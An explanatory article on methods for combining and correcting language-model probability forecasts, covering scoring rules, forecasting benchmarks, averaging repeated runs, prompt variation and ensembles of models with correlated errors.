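# Aggregating, Extremizing and Recalibrating Language-Model Probability Forecasts

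## What is a language-model forecast, and how is it scored?

A language-model forecast is a probability that a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, states for a future event, such as a 28% chance that a website will change a label on a map by July. Researchers and companies have been building automated forecasters on these models since the early 2020s, and the best now compete with professional human forecasters. A model usually gives two different answers when asked the same question twice, and its answers are often closer to 50% than the evidence warrants. People can use arithmetic to try to correct these faults afterwards. They can average many forecasts, push the result away from 50% (extremizing), rescale it based on how earlier forecasts turned out (recalibration), or blend it with a prediction market's price or a human crowd's forecast. Judging whether these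 methods work requires knowing where the probabilities come from and how people score them.

### From question to probability

In forecasting tournaments, a *bot* is a model together with its search tools, its prompts and any later processing. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) includes a record of one bot's work on the 2025 tournament question "Will WorldAtlas.com display the Gulf of America before July 1, 2025?" WorldAtlas.com is a geography website, and President Trump had ordered the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico that January.

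The bot works in a loop of at most ten steps. At each step the model reads what it has gathered, writes down a provisional probability with the evidence for and against, and picks an action: search the web, open a page, query a database, or submit. One run began at 50%. The first search found little except that attempts to rename places usually fail, and the model lowered its estimate to 5%. It then opened a WorldAtlas page, considered the executive order and the fact that Google Maps had changed its label, and raised the estimate to 65%. The estimate stayed there through seven more steps of searching, the last of which showed that WorldAtlas uses static map images. When it submitted, the model had no new evidence, but it reasoned that such sites take one to three years to update and lowered its forecast to 28%.

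Murphy ran the same bot on the same question four more times. A language model picks each word at random from the likely candidates, so two runs soon issue different searches, find different pages and produce different forecasts. The other four runs did not account for the point about static maps, and their forecasts averaged about 64%. The mean of all five was 57%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. WorldAtlas did not make the change in time, so the first run's lower forecast was more accurate than the average, though nobody could have known beforehand which run to trust.

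Metaculus, a website that collects probability forecasts on public questions, uses a simpler method for its own bots. A search service gathers news, and a single prompt gives the model the question, its background, the exact criteria for a Yes, a summary of the news and today's date. The model must write how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, and one scenario for each outcome. The prompt includes a reminder that the world mostly changes slowly. The model's answer must end with a line of the form "Probability: ZZ%", and every correction method starts from that probability.

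### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% probability occur. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that will happen than to events that won't. A forecaster can have one without the other. If five of ten questions resolve Yes, a forecaster who gives all ten a probability of 50% is calibrated but does not discriminate, while one who gives 60% to the five that resolve Yes and 40% to the rest discriminates perfectly but is poorly calibrated.

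| Forecaster | Forecasts | What happened | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% on all ten | 5 of 10 occurred | 0 |
| B | 60% on five, 40% on five | all of the 60s occurred, none of the 40s | 0.40 |
| C | 80% on five, 20% on five | 4 of the 80s occurred, 1 of the 20s | 0 |

Forecaster A is perfectly calibrated and tells nobody anything. B sorts the ten questions without a single mistake but badly undersells the fact, since events at "60%" happened every time. C is calibrated and also sorts fairly well. The last column follows a standard recipe, which Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, set out: sort the forecasts into ten bins of equal width, take the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that occurred, and average the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to its forecasts. (Ten questions are far too few for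 this in practice. Five independent events with a true probability of 80% will all happen about one time in three.)

A rule learned from B's record, reading 60% as nearly certain and 40% as nearly impossible, would make B's forecasts almost perfect. No such rule can help A, because A's ten forecasts are identical and would stay identical under any rule. Extremizing and recalibration in their usual forms don't change how the questions are ranked, so they can improve calibration but not discrimination. Averaging in other forecasts or a market price can change the ranking.

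### Scoring rules

The *Brier score* is the mean squared gap between probability and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a constant 50% scores 0.25. That is A's score. B and C both score 0.16, for different reasons, and a formula from the meteorologist Allan Murphy (not the author of the WorldAtlas experiment) separates them:

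Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

To apply it, one groups the forecasts by stated value. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated value and the frequency of Yes within each group. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency of Yes and the overall frequency. Uncertainty is the overall frequency of Yes times the overall frequency of No, which is 0.25 here, and depends only on the questions. B's score is then 0.16 − 0.25 + 0.25, and C's is 0 − 0.09 + 0.25. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, caution that such formulas suit repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain, and do not transfer easily to tournaments with mixed topics and unequal weights.

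The *log score* is the natural log of the probability given to what happened: ln(p) if the event occurred and ln(1 − p) if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and every other forecast scores lower. The choice between the two scores matters most for confident errors. The table gives the score for an event that did *not* happen.

| Stated probability | Brier score | Log score | Metaculus baseline score |
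|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.81 | −2.30 | −232 |
| 99% | 0.98 | −4.61 | −564 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | −6.91 | −897 |

Under the Brier score, the penalty for a single forecast is at most 1. A wrong 99% receives about four times the penalty of a 50%, and a wrong 99.9% receives almost the same penalty as a wrong 99%. Under the log score, a wrong 99% receives nearly seven times the penalty of a 50%, and a wrong 99.9% receives one and a half times the penalty of a wrong 99%. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* points out that a correct 99.9% gains only 0.009 over a correct 99%. The baseline score in the last column rescales the log score so that 50% earns 0 and certainty in the right answer earns 100. On this scale, one wrong 99% cancels out more than five perfect forecasts. A correction that pushes probabilities toward 0 or 1 can therefore improve the Brier score while worsening the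 log score on the same questions.

Both scores are *proper*, meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. In an example from Metaculus, a forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance. On the baseline scale, stating 80% earns 28 points on average, stating 90% earns 21, and stating 99% loses 34. Extremizing therefore improves the score on average only when the original forecast was less extreme than the evidence supported.

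Squared probabilities are hard to read, and Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, proposed a friendlier scale:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(mean Brier score))

Perfect foresight earns an index of 100, and a constant 50% earns 50. Forecaster B, with a Brier score of 0.16, earns 60, the same as someone who always gives 60% to what happens. The index is not the percentage of correct answers, since B was on the right side of 50% all ten times. One wrong 99% forecast among a hundred questions, with a Brier score of 0.10 on the rest, lowers the index from 68.4 to 67.0. Kučinskas and colleagues first described the index as strictly proper and corrected this in March 2026. On a single question it reduces to the absolute error, which rewards rounding every forecast to 0 or 100%. This distortion is very small with ten independent questions, and because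 the root is taken after averaging, the index ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score.

### Log odds

Most corrections work on a different scale from probability. The *log odds* of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)).

| Probability | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds | 1:99 | 1:19 | 1:9 | 1:4 | 1:1 | 4:1 | 9:1 | 19:1 | 99:1 |
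| Log odds | −4.60 | −2.94 | −2.20 | −1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 2.94 | 4.60 |

The log-odds scale stretches differences near 0 and 100%. A rise of nine percentage points adds 0.36 to the log odds when it goes from 50% to 59%, but 2.40 when it goes from 90% to 99%. The scale suits evidence because Bayes' rule becomes addition on it. News that is four times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't adds ln 4, or 1.39, from any starting point, which raises a forecast of 50% to 80% and one of 80% to 94%. Forecasts of exactly 0 or 100% have infinite log odds, so anyone working on this scale has to cap them first. Murphy's bot keeps its submissions between 2% and 98%.

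### ForecastBench and FutureEval

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from two ongoing competitions. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is an automated benchmark that issues new questions every two weeks about events whose outcomes are not yet known. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes the format used since a revision in October 2025, in which each round has 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Software generates dataset questions from templates and public data series, such as whether riots in the Philippines will exceed their recent average. Forecasters answer each dataset question for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. The original design also paired questions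 and asked for the probability of each combination of outcomes.

ForecastBench averages market and dataset scores with equal weight, after adjusting for difficulty so that forecasters who answered different questions can be compared. Its baseline leaderboard is for bare models, while its tournament leaderboard allows search, fine-tuning and ensembles and shows models the market's price for each market question. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that in August 2026 a forecaster who simply returned that price, by then ten days old, would have scored 70.93 on the Brier Index for market questions, so a market score in the high sixties is worse than copying the price. Scores from different dates are also hard to compare. The benchmark's *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, made their forecasts in 2024, yet Dominus found that their published market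 index fell by 4.7 points over four months of 2026 because the question pool had become harder. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, compares models with those same 2024 forecasts; the institute planned a new round of human forecasts for the fall.

Metaculus now calls its AI benchmark FutureEval. According to Metaculus's *FutureEval*, the benchmark has three parts: a leaderboard of models that all receive the same fixed prompt, tournaments for outside developers' bots, and a human baseline. The main tournament runs every four months. In spring 2026, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions, some of them numeric or multiple-choice. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that bots could not copy them. This is the main difference from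 ForecastBench's tournament board, where anyone can copy. Metaculus scores only the forecast a bot has standing at a set time, and it does not require bots to update.

To compare bots with humans, Metaculus forms a team of ten bots and a team of the ten professionals, and on binary questions takes the median of each team's forecasts. It picks the bots by their results on questions the professionals did not answer, so a bot cannot get onto the team through luck on the shared questions. The *head-to-head score* compares the two aggregates by subtracting the professionals' log score from the bots' and multiplying by 100. If the bots' median gives 80% to what happens and the professionals' median gives 70%, the bots gain 100 × ln(0.8/0.7), or about 13 points, on that question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an average score of −0.26, a statistical tie.

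Neither competition samples the questions that a government or an investor would choose. The technical report *AIA Forecaster* (2025) cites ForecastBench questions about chess players' ratings and Metaculus questions about podcast rankings. Accuracy on such questions may be a poor guide to accuracy in any particular field.

### Backtests and live tests

Both competitions are *live tests*, in which forecasters submit their forecasts before anyone knows the answer. A *backtest* uses questions with known answers and withholds later information from the model. It takes hours instead of months, and a researcher can change one part of a bot and run it again on the same questions, which a live test does not allow once the events have happened. The danger is *leakage*, which can occur because the model's training data may include the outcome or a search may return a page from after the forecast date.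 When Murphy backtested his bot, he used models whose stated training cutoffs preceded the forecast dates, filtered searches by date, had a language model screen the results, cut off data series at the forecast date and blocked sites that would hold the answers. An audit still flagged later information in 1.5% of the search results that got through.

Much of the research on aggregation falls between the two. Peng and colleagues took forecasts that ForecastBench had collected before the events, then fitted and compared rules for combining them once the outcomes were known. Leakage cannot have affected the forecasts, but the analyst chooses the rule already knowing the outcomes, and anyone who tries enough rules will find one that scores well by luck. The usual defence, which Peng and colleagues adopted for their weights, is to fit on one set of questions and score on another.

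## How much does averaging several runs of one model help?

The simplest correction is to ask the same model the same question several times and average the answers. This requires no record of past outcomes and no second model, only money for the extra runs. On any question, the Brier score of the averaged forecast can't be worse than the average Brier score of the individual runs.

### The ambiguity decomposition

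Suppose K runs give the probabilities p₁ to p_K, with mean p̄, and the outcome o is 1 or 0. Each run's error has two parts, its distance from the mean and the mean's distance from the outcome:

pₖ − o = (pₖ − p̄) + (p̄ − o)

Squaring the right-hand side gives (pₖ − p̄)² + (p̄ − o)², plus a cross term, 2(pₖ − p̄)(p̄ − o). Now average over all K runs. The distances of the runs from their own mean cancel out, so the cross term vanishes. What remains, after rearranging, is

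(p̄ − o)² = mean of (pₖ − o)² − mean of (pₖ − p̄)²

The error of the average equals the average error of the runs minus the variance of the runs around their mean. Machine-learning researchers call this the *ambiguity decomposition*. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1994 paper on neural networks by Krogh and Vedelsby.

Averaging runs gives a squared error lower than the mean of their individual errors, and the gain equals the variance of their forecasts. Suppose one run gives 60% and another gives 80%. If the event happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.10, while their average forecast of 70% has an error of 0.09. If the event does not happen, their errors are 0.36 and 0.64, with a mean of 0.50, while the average forecast has an error of 0.49. The gain is 0.01 in both cases, which equals the variance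 because each forecast is 10 points from the average (0.1² = 0.01). The variance does not depend on the outcome, so a forecaster can calculate the gain before the outcome is known.

The guarantee is relative to a run picked at random, and the best run often beats the average. In the WorldAtlas example, the five runs averaged 57% and the event did not happen. The average scored 0.32, slightly better than the score of about 0.36 expected from a run picked at random. But it did worse than the one skeptical run, which gave 28% and scored 0.08, and worse than a constant forecast of 50%, which would have scored 0.25.

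How fast the gain grows with the number of runs follows from one more step. Treat the runs on a question as independent draws from a distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The expected Brier score of a K-run average is then

(μ − o)² + σ²/K

| Runs averaged | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of run-to-run variance removed | 0% | 50% | 67% | 80% | 90% | 93% |

Averaging more runs reduces only σ²/K, the error from random variation between runs. It doesn't remove errors that every run shares, such as those that arise when the model misreads the criteria for a Yes or its search engine hasn't indexed the crucial page.

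A similar guarantee holds for the log score, but the gain depends on the outcome. For the runs at 60% and 80%, averaging improves the log score by 0.010 if the event happens and by 0.059 if it does not. Murphy proves the guarantee for both scores and for the Brier Index.

### Mean, median, trimmed mean and log-odds pool

People use four basic rules to combine runs. The mean is a linear pool with equal weights. The median is the middle forecast, or the midpoint of the middle two. A trimmed mean drops the most extreme forecasts, such as the highest and lowest, and averages the rest. A log-odds pool converts each probability to log odds, averages those, and converts the result back to a probability. With equal weights, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds.

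Take runs of 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.85. The mean and the median are both 0.70, and the trimmed mean is 0.683. The log odds are 0.41, 0.62, 0.85, 0.85 and 1.73, which average 0.89, and converting back gives 0.709. The four rules barely differ. They separate when one run is far from the others:

| Runs | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.70, 0.85 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.683 | 0.709 |
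| 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.70, 0.99 | 0.728 | 0.700 | 0.683 | 0.812 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.50 | 0.860 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.913 |

In the second row, one run's forecast has jumped to 99%. The median and trimmed mean don't change, the mean moves by 3 points, and the log-odds pool moves by 10, because 99% is an extreme value on the log-odds scale. Whether the larger move is good depends on why the run's forecast was so high. The run may have found a decisive article or confused this year's election with the last one.

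The third row shows a technical failure. Murphy's bot counts a run as 50% if it crashes or times out without an estimate. If four runs give 95% and a fifth fails, the failed run lowers the mean by 9 points and the log-odds pool by about 4. Discarding failed runs before pooling avoids the problem under either rule.

When all the runs fall on the same side of 50%, the log-odds pool is at least as far from 50% as the mean is, so it extremizes slightly without anyone choosing a factor. But under the Brier score it loses the guarantee of doing at least as well, on average, as a run picked at random. Suppose two runs give 50% and 99% and the event does not happen. Their squared errors average 0.62. The mean, 74.5%, scores 0.56, but the log-odds pool, at 91%, scores 0.83. The guarantee still holds under the log score, because the penalty is a convex function of the log odds. Under the Brier score,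 the case for log-odds pooling has to rest on data.

### What repeated runs gained in two bots

The fullest published test is in *AIA Forecaster*, a paper by researchers at the investment firm Bridgewater about their forecasting bot. Several copies of a model, by default OpenAI's o3, research a question separately, choosing searches as they go, and each produces a probability. A supervising model then investigates their disagreements, and a final step rescales the result. The averaging scores below exclude these last two steps.

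The Bridgewater team backtested its bot on two main kinds of test set. One kind consists of questions from ForecastBench, including a set of 498 from the benchmark's July 2024 round. The other, MarketLiquid, covers 322 prediction markets on politics, economics and technology that resolved in April and May 2025, excluding any that were open for less than a week or traded fewer than 5,000 contracts. The bot forecast each market as of five dates, which makes 1,610 questions. MarketLiquid is harder; the full bot scored 0.126 on it, compared with 0.108 on the ForecastBench set.

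On the 498 ForecastBench questions, the results were:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run, picked at random for each question | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Median of ten runs | 0.1138 |
| Trimmed mean of ten runs | 0.1142 |

Averaging lowered the score by 0.0042, or about 3.6%. The three pooling rules differ from one another by at most 0.0004, about a tenth of that reduction, so these results give no reason to prefer the median over the mean. When the team turned off web search but kept the averaging, the score rose from 0.1140 to 0.1230, a change about twice as large as the one from adding nine runs.

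The exact size of the gain is uncertain because the baseline score depends on which run is randomly picked for each question. In a separate comparison on the same questions, the report gives the score without aggregation as 0.1199, which would make the gain 0.0059. The two baseline scores differ by 0.0017, which is large relative to the gain.

The formula above gives a rough estimate of how much the bot's forecasts vary between runs. If averaging ten independent runs removes nine tenths of the variance and this lowers the Brier score by 0.0042, the full variance is about 0.0047. That corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points between runs on the same question. Averaging five runs should give a score of about 0.1145, and averaging an unlimited number about 0.1135. By this estimate, 96% of a single run's Brier score would remain however many runs were averaged. Part of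 that remainder is real uncertainty about the world, which no forecaster could remove, and part is error shared by all the runs.

The team tested how the number of runs affects the Brier score on MarketLiquid, where the larger set of questions makes small differences easier to see. They generated 50 runs per question and repeatedly drew smaller groups from them. The score fell sharply between one run and five but only modestly between five and fifteen, as the formula predicts. They chose ten runs as a conservative standard.

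They also found that with a single run per question, the average score over all 1,610 questions still varied a great deal from draw to draw. If two bots are each run only once, the difference between their scores may therefore be due to chance. Murphy's results support this. He scored 12 versions of his bot, five times each, on 400 questions. Differences between the questions accounted for 62% of the variance in scores, and differences between the versions accounted for under 3%. The remaining 35% combined run-to-run noise with the tendency of some versions to do better on certain questions.

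The distinctive feature of Murphy's bot, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, is a written record of probability and evidence that it updates at every step. To test averaging, he ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 400 ForecastBench questions from autumn 2025, half market and half dataset, and withheld market prices and historical base rates from the model. The Brier Index rose as he increased the number of runs averaged from one to five. Averaging log odds did slightly better than averaging probabilities, though he notes in an appendix that the advantage was not consistent. Some of the advantage may come from how the two rules treat crashed runs.

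Murphy also tried moving the pooled forecast back toward 50% when five runs disagreed widely, since that might mean the evidence is thin. His rule multiplied the average log odds by a factor that fell as the runs spread out. He tuned how steeply it fell on all the questions but one and tested the rule on the one left out. Tuning gave a factor of 1, meaning no pull toward 50%.

Averaging helps more when a model's runs vary widely, but for two Gemini models, reducing the variation at its source worked better than averaging it out. On market questions, this time with the market price in the prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had a typical standard deviation of 9.4 points without the written record and 3.0 points with it. By the decomposition, averaging unlimited runs could gain about 0.009 on a question with the wider spread and about 0.001 on one with the narrower spread. With five runs averaged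 in both versions, the bot with the record still scored 5.3 points better on the Brier Index. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash showed the same pattern. With the record, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a slightly larger spread, and its accuracy on market questions did not measurably change.

Each additional run costs as much as the last. Five runs on each of Murphy's 400 questions cost about $250, or roughly 12 cents a run. Going from five runs to ten would double the cost and remove another tenth of a single run's variance. For a bot as noisy as Bridgewater's, that would improve the Brier score by about 0.0005.

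### Does varying the prompt add anything?

Repeated runs use the same instructions, so any bias those instructions cause will appear in every run. An obvious remedy is to ask the question in several ways and average the forecasts.

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early bot that combined six forecasts for each question. The bot searched news archives, had a model rate the articles for relevance, and summarized the 15 most relevant. GPT-4 then made three forecasts from those summaries, one with each of the best three of 15 candidate prompts. The top prompt had the model rephrase the question, argue for both outcomes, weigh the arguments, and check itself for over- or underconfidence. The other three forecasts came from a version of GPT-4 that the team had fine-tuned on reasoning that had led to better forecasts than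 the human crowd's. The bot combined the six with a trimmed mean, which the team chose because it did better on a validation set than the mean, the median, the geometric mean and a method in which a model picks the most consistent answer.

The bot scored 0.179 on 914 test questions, against 0.149 for the human crowd, which was a good result for models of that time. It is weak evidence about the effect of varying prompts, because the six forecasts differed in model as well as in wording. Without the fine-tuned model the score was 0.186, so at least some of the benefit came from training. ForecastBench's original 2024 baselines have the same limitation, since they pooled forecasts from three models under three prompts each, and the pooled score alone cannot separate the effect of varying models from that of varying prompts.

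Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested the effect of prompt wording alone. They wrote a control prompt that asked only for a probability in a fixed format, and 37 variations on it, such as telling the model to start from the historical frequency of similar events, to reason step by step, or to beware of overconfidence. Four models from 2024 answered 100 ForecastBench questions with every prompt, without web search and with output randomness set to the minimum.

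None of the 37 prompt variations beat the control by a statistically significant margin. The most successful, which asked the model to think in frequencies, lowered the Brier score by 0.014, and starting from base rates lowered it by 0.011. With so many prompts tested, chance alone could produce differences that large. Two prompts did significantly worse than the control. One, which called for Bayesian reasoning, raised the score by 0.030, and the other, called Propose-Evaluate-Select, raised it by 0.033. Those two also produced the boldest forecasts, averaging 20 and 17.5 points away from 50%, compared with 13 for the control. Step-by-step reasoning made forecasts nearly as bold without a similar rise in the score, so boldness alone doesn't explain the worse results. A second study added longer combined prompts and OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, and again found no prompt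 that reliably helped. Metaculus later ran two rounds of automated prompt optimization, in which prompts with "Bayesian" in their titles again did significantly worse.

These results are for one prompt at a time, and a prompt that makes no difference by itself could still improve an average. The decomposition gives the Brier score of an equally weighted pool of two prompts as the mean of their two scores minus a quarter of the squared gap between their forecasts. If the prompts are equally accurate, any disagreement between them improves the score, but a typical gap of 10 points improves it by only 0.0025. If one prompt's score is 0.030 worse, like the Bayesian prompt's, the two forecasts must typically differ by about 25 points for the pool to beat the better prompt alone.

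Few studies have tested such pools directly. Metaculus has tried averaging over personas, where the same model answers as several different characters, once with an informal bot in early 2025 and once in an unpublished experiment with a sample of 30. Both showed little or no improvement. A sample of 30 is too small to detect a gain of a few thousandths, so the tests rule out a large benefit but not a small one. In Schoenegger and colleagues' study, telling the model that it was a superforecaster changed its Brier score by 0.001.

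New searches are a more promising source of variety than reworded prompts. Bridgewater's and Murphy's bots repeat the whole search on every run, so a later run can find a page that an earlier one missed. Halawi and colleagues' prompts all used the same summaries, and Aitchison and colleagues gathered the evidence once and drew three forecasts from each model on it, so neither approach could recover an article missing from the shared material. Even with fresh research, every run relies on the same model's knowledge and habits of judgment. Aitchison and colleagues argue that a second forecast from one model therefore carries only a fraction of the information in a forecast from a different model of similar skill.

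## Which models should be combined, and how many?

Runs of one model share that model's mistakes, so the obvious next step is to add other models. These help more the more their errors differ, but models trained on similar text often make the same mistakes.

### The limit set by correlated errors

Suppose K forecasters are equally accurate, and each forecaster's errors (forecast minus outcome) average zero over many questions. The variance of each forecaster's errors, v, then equals the Brier score. Let r be the correlation between any two forecasters' errors, which is 1 if their errors are always the same and 0 if their errors are unrelated.

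The variance of the sum of K errors contains K terms of size v, one for each forecaster, and K(K − 1) terms of size rv, one for each ordered pair. Dividing by K² gives the variance of the average:

v/K + (1 − 1/K) × rv = rv + (1 − r)v/K

As K grows, the last term approaches zero and the average's error approaches rv. The table shows the effect for forecasters who each have a Brier score of 0.10.

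| Correlation of errors | 1 member | 2 members | 5 members | 10 members | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.075 | 0.060 | 0.055 | 0.050 |
| 0.7 | 0.100 | 0.085 | 0.076 | 0.073 | 0.070 |
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.092 | 0.091 | 0.090 |

If models are correlated at 0.9, adding more of them would lower the score by at most 0.010, and the second model alone provides half of that reduction. Two models correlated at 0.7 score 0.085, which is lower than any number of models correlated at 0.9 can reach.

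High correlations are normal in forecasting because every forecaster's error depends partly on the same outcome. If an event that everyone thought likely fails to happen, all the forecasters miss together. Given a rough value of v, r can be estimated before any outcomes are known. Subtracting one forecast from another cancels the outcome, so the mean squared gap between two forecasters' probabilities equals 2v(1 − r). With v at 0.10, a correlation of 0.9 means a typical gap of 14 percentage points, and a correlation of 0.7 means a gap of 24. Two models that typically differ by only 5 points have a correlation of nearly 0.99, and averaging an unlimited number of such models would improve the Brier score by about 0.001.

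Researchers have measured how strongly models' errors correlate in question answering, a related task. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, gave 12 models true-or-false versions of medical exam questions. They treated each error as the product of two hidden influences, a difficulty that all models face and a weakness particular to one model. On this hidden scale, errors correlated at about 0.7 to 0.8 within a family, such as OpenAI's models, and at about 0.4 to 0.5 between families. They also proved that if every model is right with probability α and every pair has the same correlation ρ, even the best possible way of combining an unlimited number of models still gives wrong answers at a rate of

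Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are right 75% of the time, the average correlation in the medical test, 0.55, implies a floor of 18% wrong answers. A correlation of 0.8 implies 23%, hardly better than one model's 25%.

Turkmen and colleagues also proved that if errors were independent, the best team of five would be the five most accurate models. In their medical test, however, ranking by accuracy filled the first four places with OpenAI models, and the resulting team of five got 17.0% of questions wrong. A selection rule that also accounted for shared errors chose strong models from several companies and got 16.3% wrong. A third rule gave low overlap in errors priority over accuracy. By the third pick it had added GPT-4.1-nano, which was right only 67% of the time, and the team's error rate levelled off at around 17.3%. These differences are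 small, and exam questions have settled answers, so the results are better evidence about how to choose models than about how much a forecaster would gain.

### Twelve models against 925 people

Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, ran the best-known early test of a crowd of models. Between October 2023 and January 2024 they asked twelve models, including GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and Falcon, 31 yes-or-no questions from a public Metaculus tournament. They queried each model three times within 48 hours of a question opening and took the median of all the answers. Nobody yet knew the outcomes, so leakage was impossible. They compared this median with the median human forecast at about the same time in the tournament, which had 925 participants.

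The models' median had a Brier score of 0.20 and the human median 0.19, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.85). With only 31 questions, the comparison is imprecise. A rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations gives a 95% interval running from a lead of 0.07 for the models to a lead of 0.09 for the humans. The models also passed a test of equivalence, but it counted any difference smaller than 0.081 as equivalent. The human crowd beat a constant forecast of 50% by only 0.06, so a machine crowd that always forecast 50% would have fallen within that margin. The models did separately beat the 50% benchmark (p = 0.026). The tests of difference and equivalence both treated the two sets of scores as if they came from different questions. Comparing the crowds question by question would probably have given a narrower interval.

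GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, better than the twelve-model crowd that included it. Half the models scored 0.23 or worse, and the weakest, Cohere's Coral, scored 0.38. The only significant differences between models involved Coral, so GPT-4's lead may have been luck. The team also could not have known in advance to rely on GPT-4, which had not significantly beaten a constant forecast of 50% in an earlier tournament. Averaging could not remove the models' shared bias toward high probabilities. Their forecasts averaged 57%, but only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened.

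All twelve models in this experiment are now obsolete, and the claim that machines can rival a human crowd has better support than the experiment gave it. The Forecasting Research Institute judged in July 2026 that AI models had likely caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench. That doesn't show that pooling a dozen models of mixed quality works, because the newer models are far stronger and many of the leading systems can search for news.

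A recent follow-up shows that a crowd of models can forecast poorly without current information. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) tested 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on questions from the play-money prediction market Manifold. The models answered briefly and from memory. On 94 questions that resolved after every model's training cutoff, their mean forecast scored 0.313 and their median 0.343, both worse than always saying 50%. Weighting the models based on earlier questions did better, but the unweighted crowd was confidently wrong too often for averaging to correct. The test is weak evidence about bots that search and reason at length.

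Choosing models by their scores on old questions may favor those that remember the answers. On Douven's original set of 208 questions, many of which had resolved before the newer models' cutoffs, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked second of the fifteen models and Llama 3.1 8B fourteenth. On the 94 later questions, Opus ranked ninth and Llama sixth. Some of that change is due to chance, but models were also markedly more accurate on events from before their own cutoffs.

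### Which five runs should a forecaster buy?

Aitchison and colleagues, who work at the forecasting company Mantic, asked which models a bot should use if it is limited to five forecasts per question.

Their test set was 113 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus's bot tournament for the second quarter of 2025, such as whether Discord would announce plans to go public before July. They used five models. Four were general models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The fifth was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that Mantic had fine-tuned on other forecasting questions. Each model made three forecasts per question. The team combined the forecasts with a weighted mean, limited the result to between 5% and 95%, and scored it on Metaculus's baseline scale.

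The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much two models' forecasts differ, and is zero when they are identical. By this measure, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were close to Gemini 3 Pro, while Grok 4 and the fine-tuned model were further away. All five were within a few points of one another in accuracy. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two. Adding the fine-tuned model to that pair gained about 2.7 points, and the best three-way mix gave it 56% of the weight, with 26% for Gemini and 18% for GPT-5.

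They then scored all 101 ways of drawing five forecasts from the five models with no more than three from any one. For each model in the best-scoring combination, they also found the best combination that excluded it. The difference between the two scores measures how hard the model is to replace.

| Model | Places in the best team | Points lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 1 | about 1.7 |
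| Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b | 2 | about 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | under 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | under 0.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 0 |

Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy on its own, but removing it hurt the combined forecast the most. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were close to interchangeable, so if either was removed, the remaining models could make up nearly all of the loss. This matches the correlation formula, which predicts that when candidates are about equally good, the most distinctive one adds the most.

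The evidence for this ranking is thin. The best allocation was chosen and scored on the same 113 questions, so some of its advantage, and therefore some of the measured replaceability, is luck. The measure also can't be negative, since by definition no team without Grok beats the best team overall. A loss of 1.7 points per question is 192 points over the whole set, and doubling the probability given to what happened adds 100 points on a single question. The team with Grok could therefore owe its whole advantage to two questions on which it gave the outcome twice the probability that the team without Grok did. Aitchison and colleagues treat the order of the contributions as solid and the sizes as indicative, but there are no confidence intervals, so the order is uncertain too. Choosing a team on one tournament and scoring it on the next would be a much stronger test.

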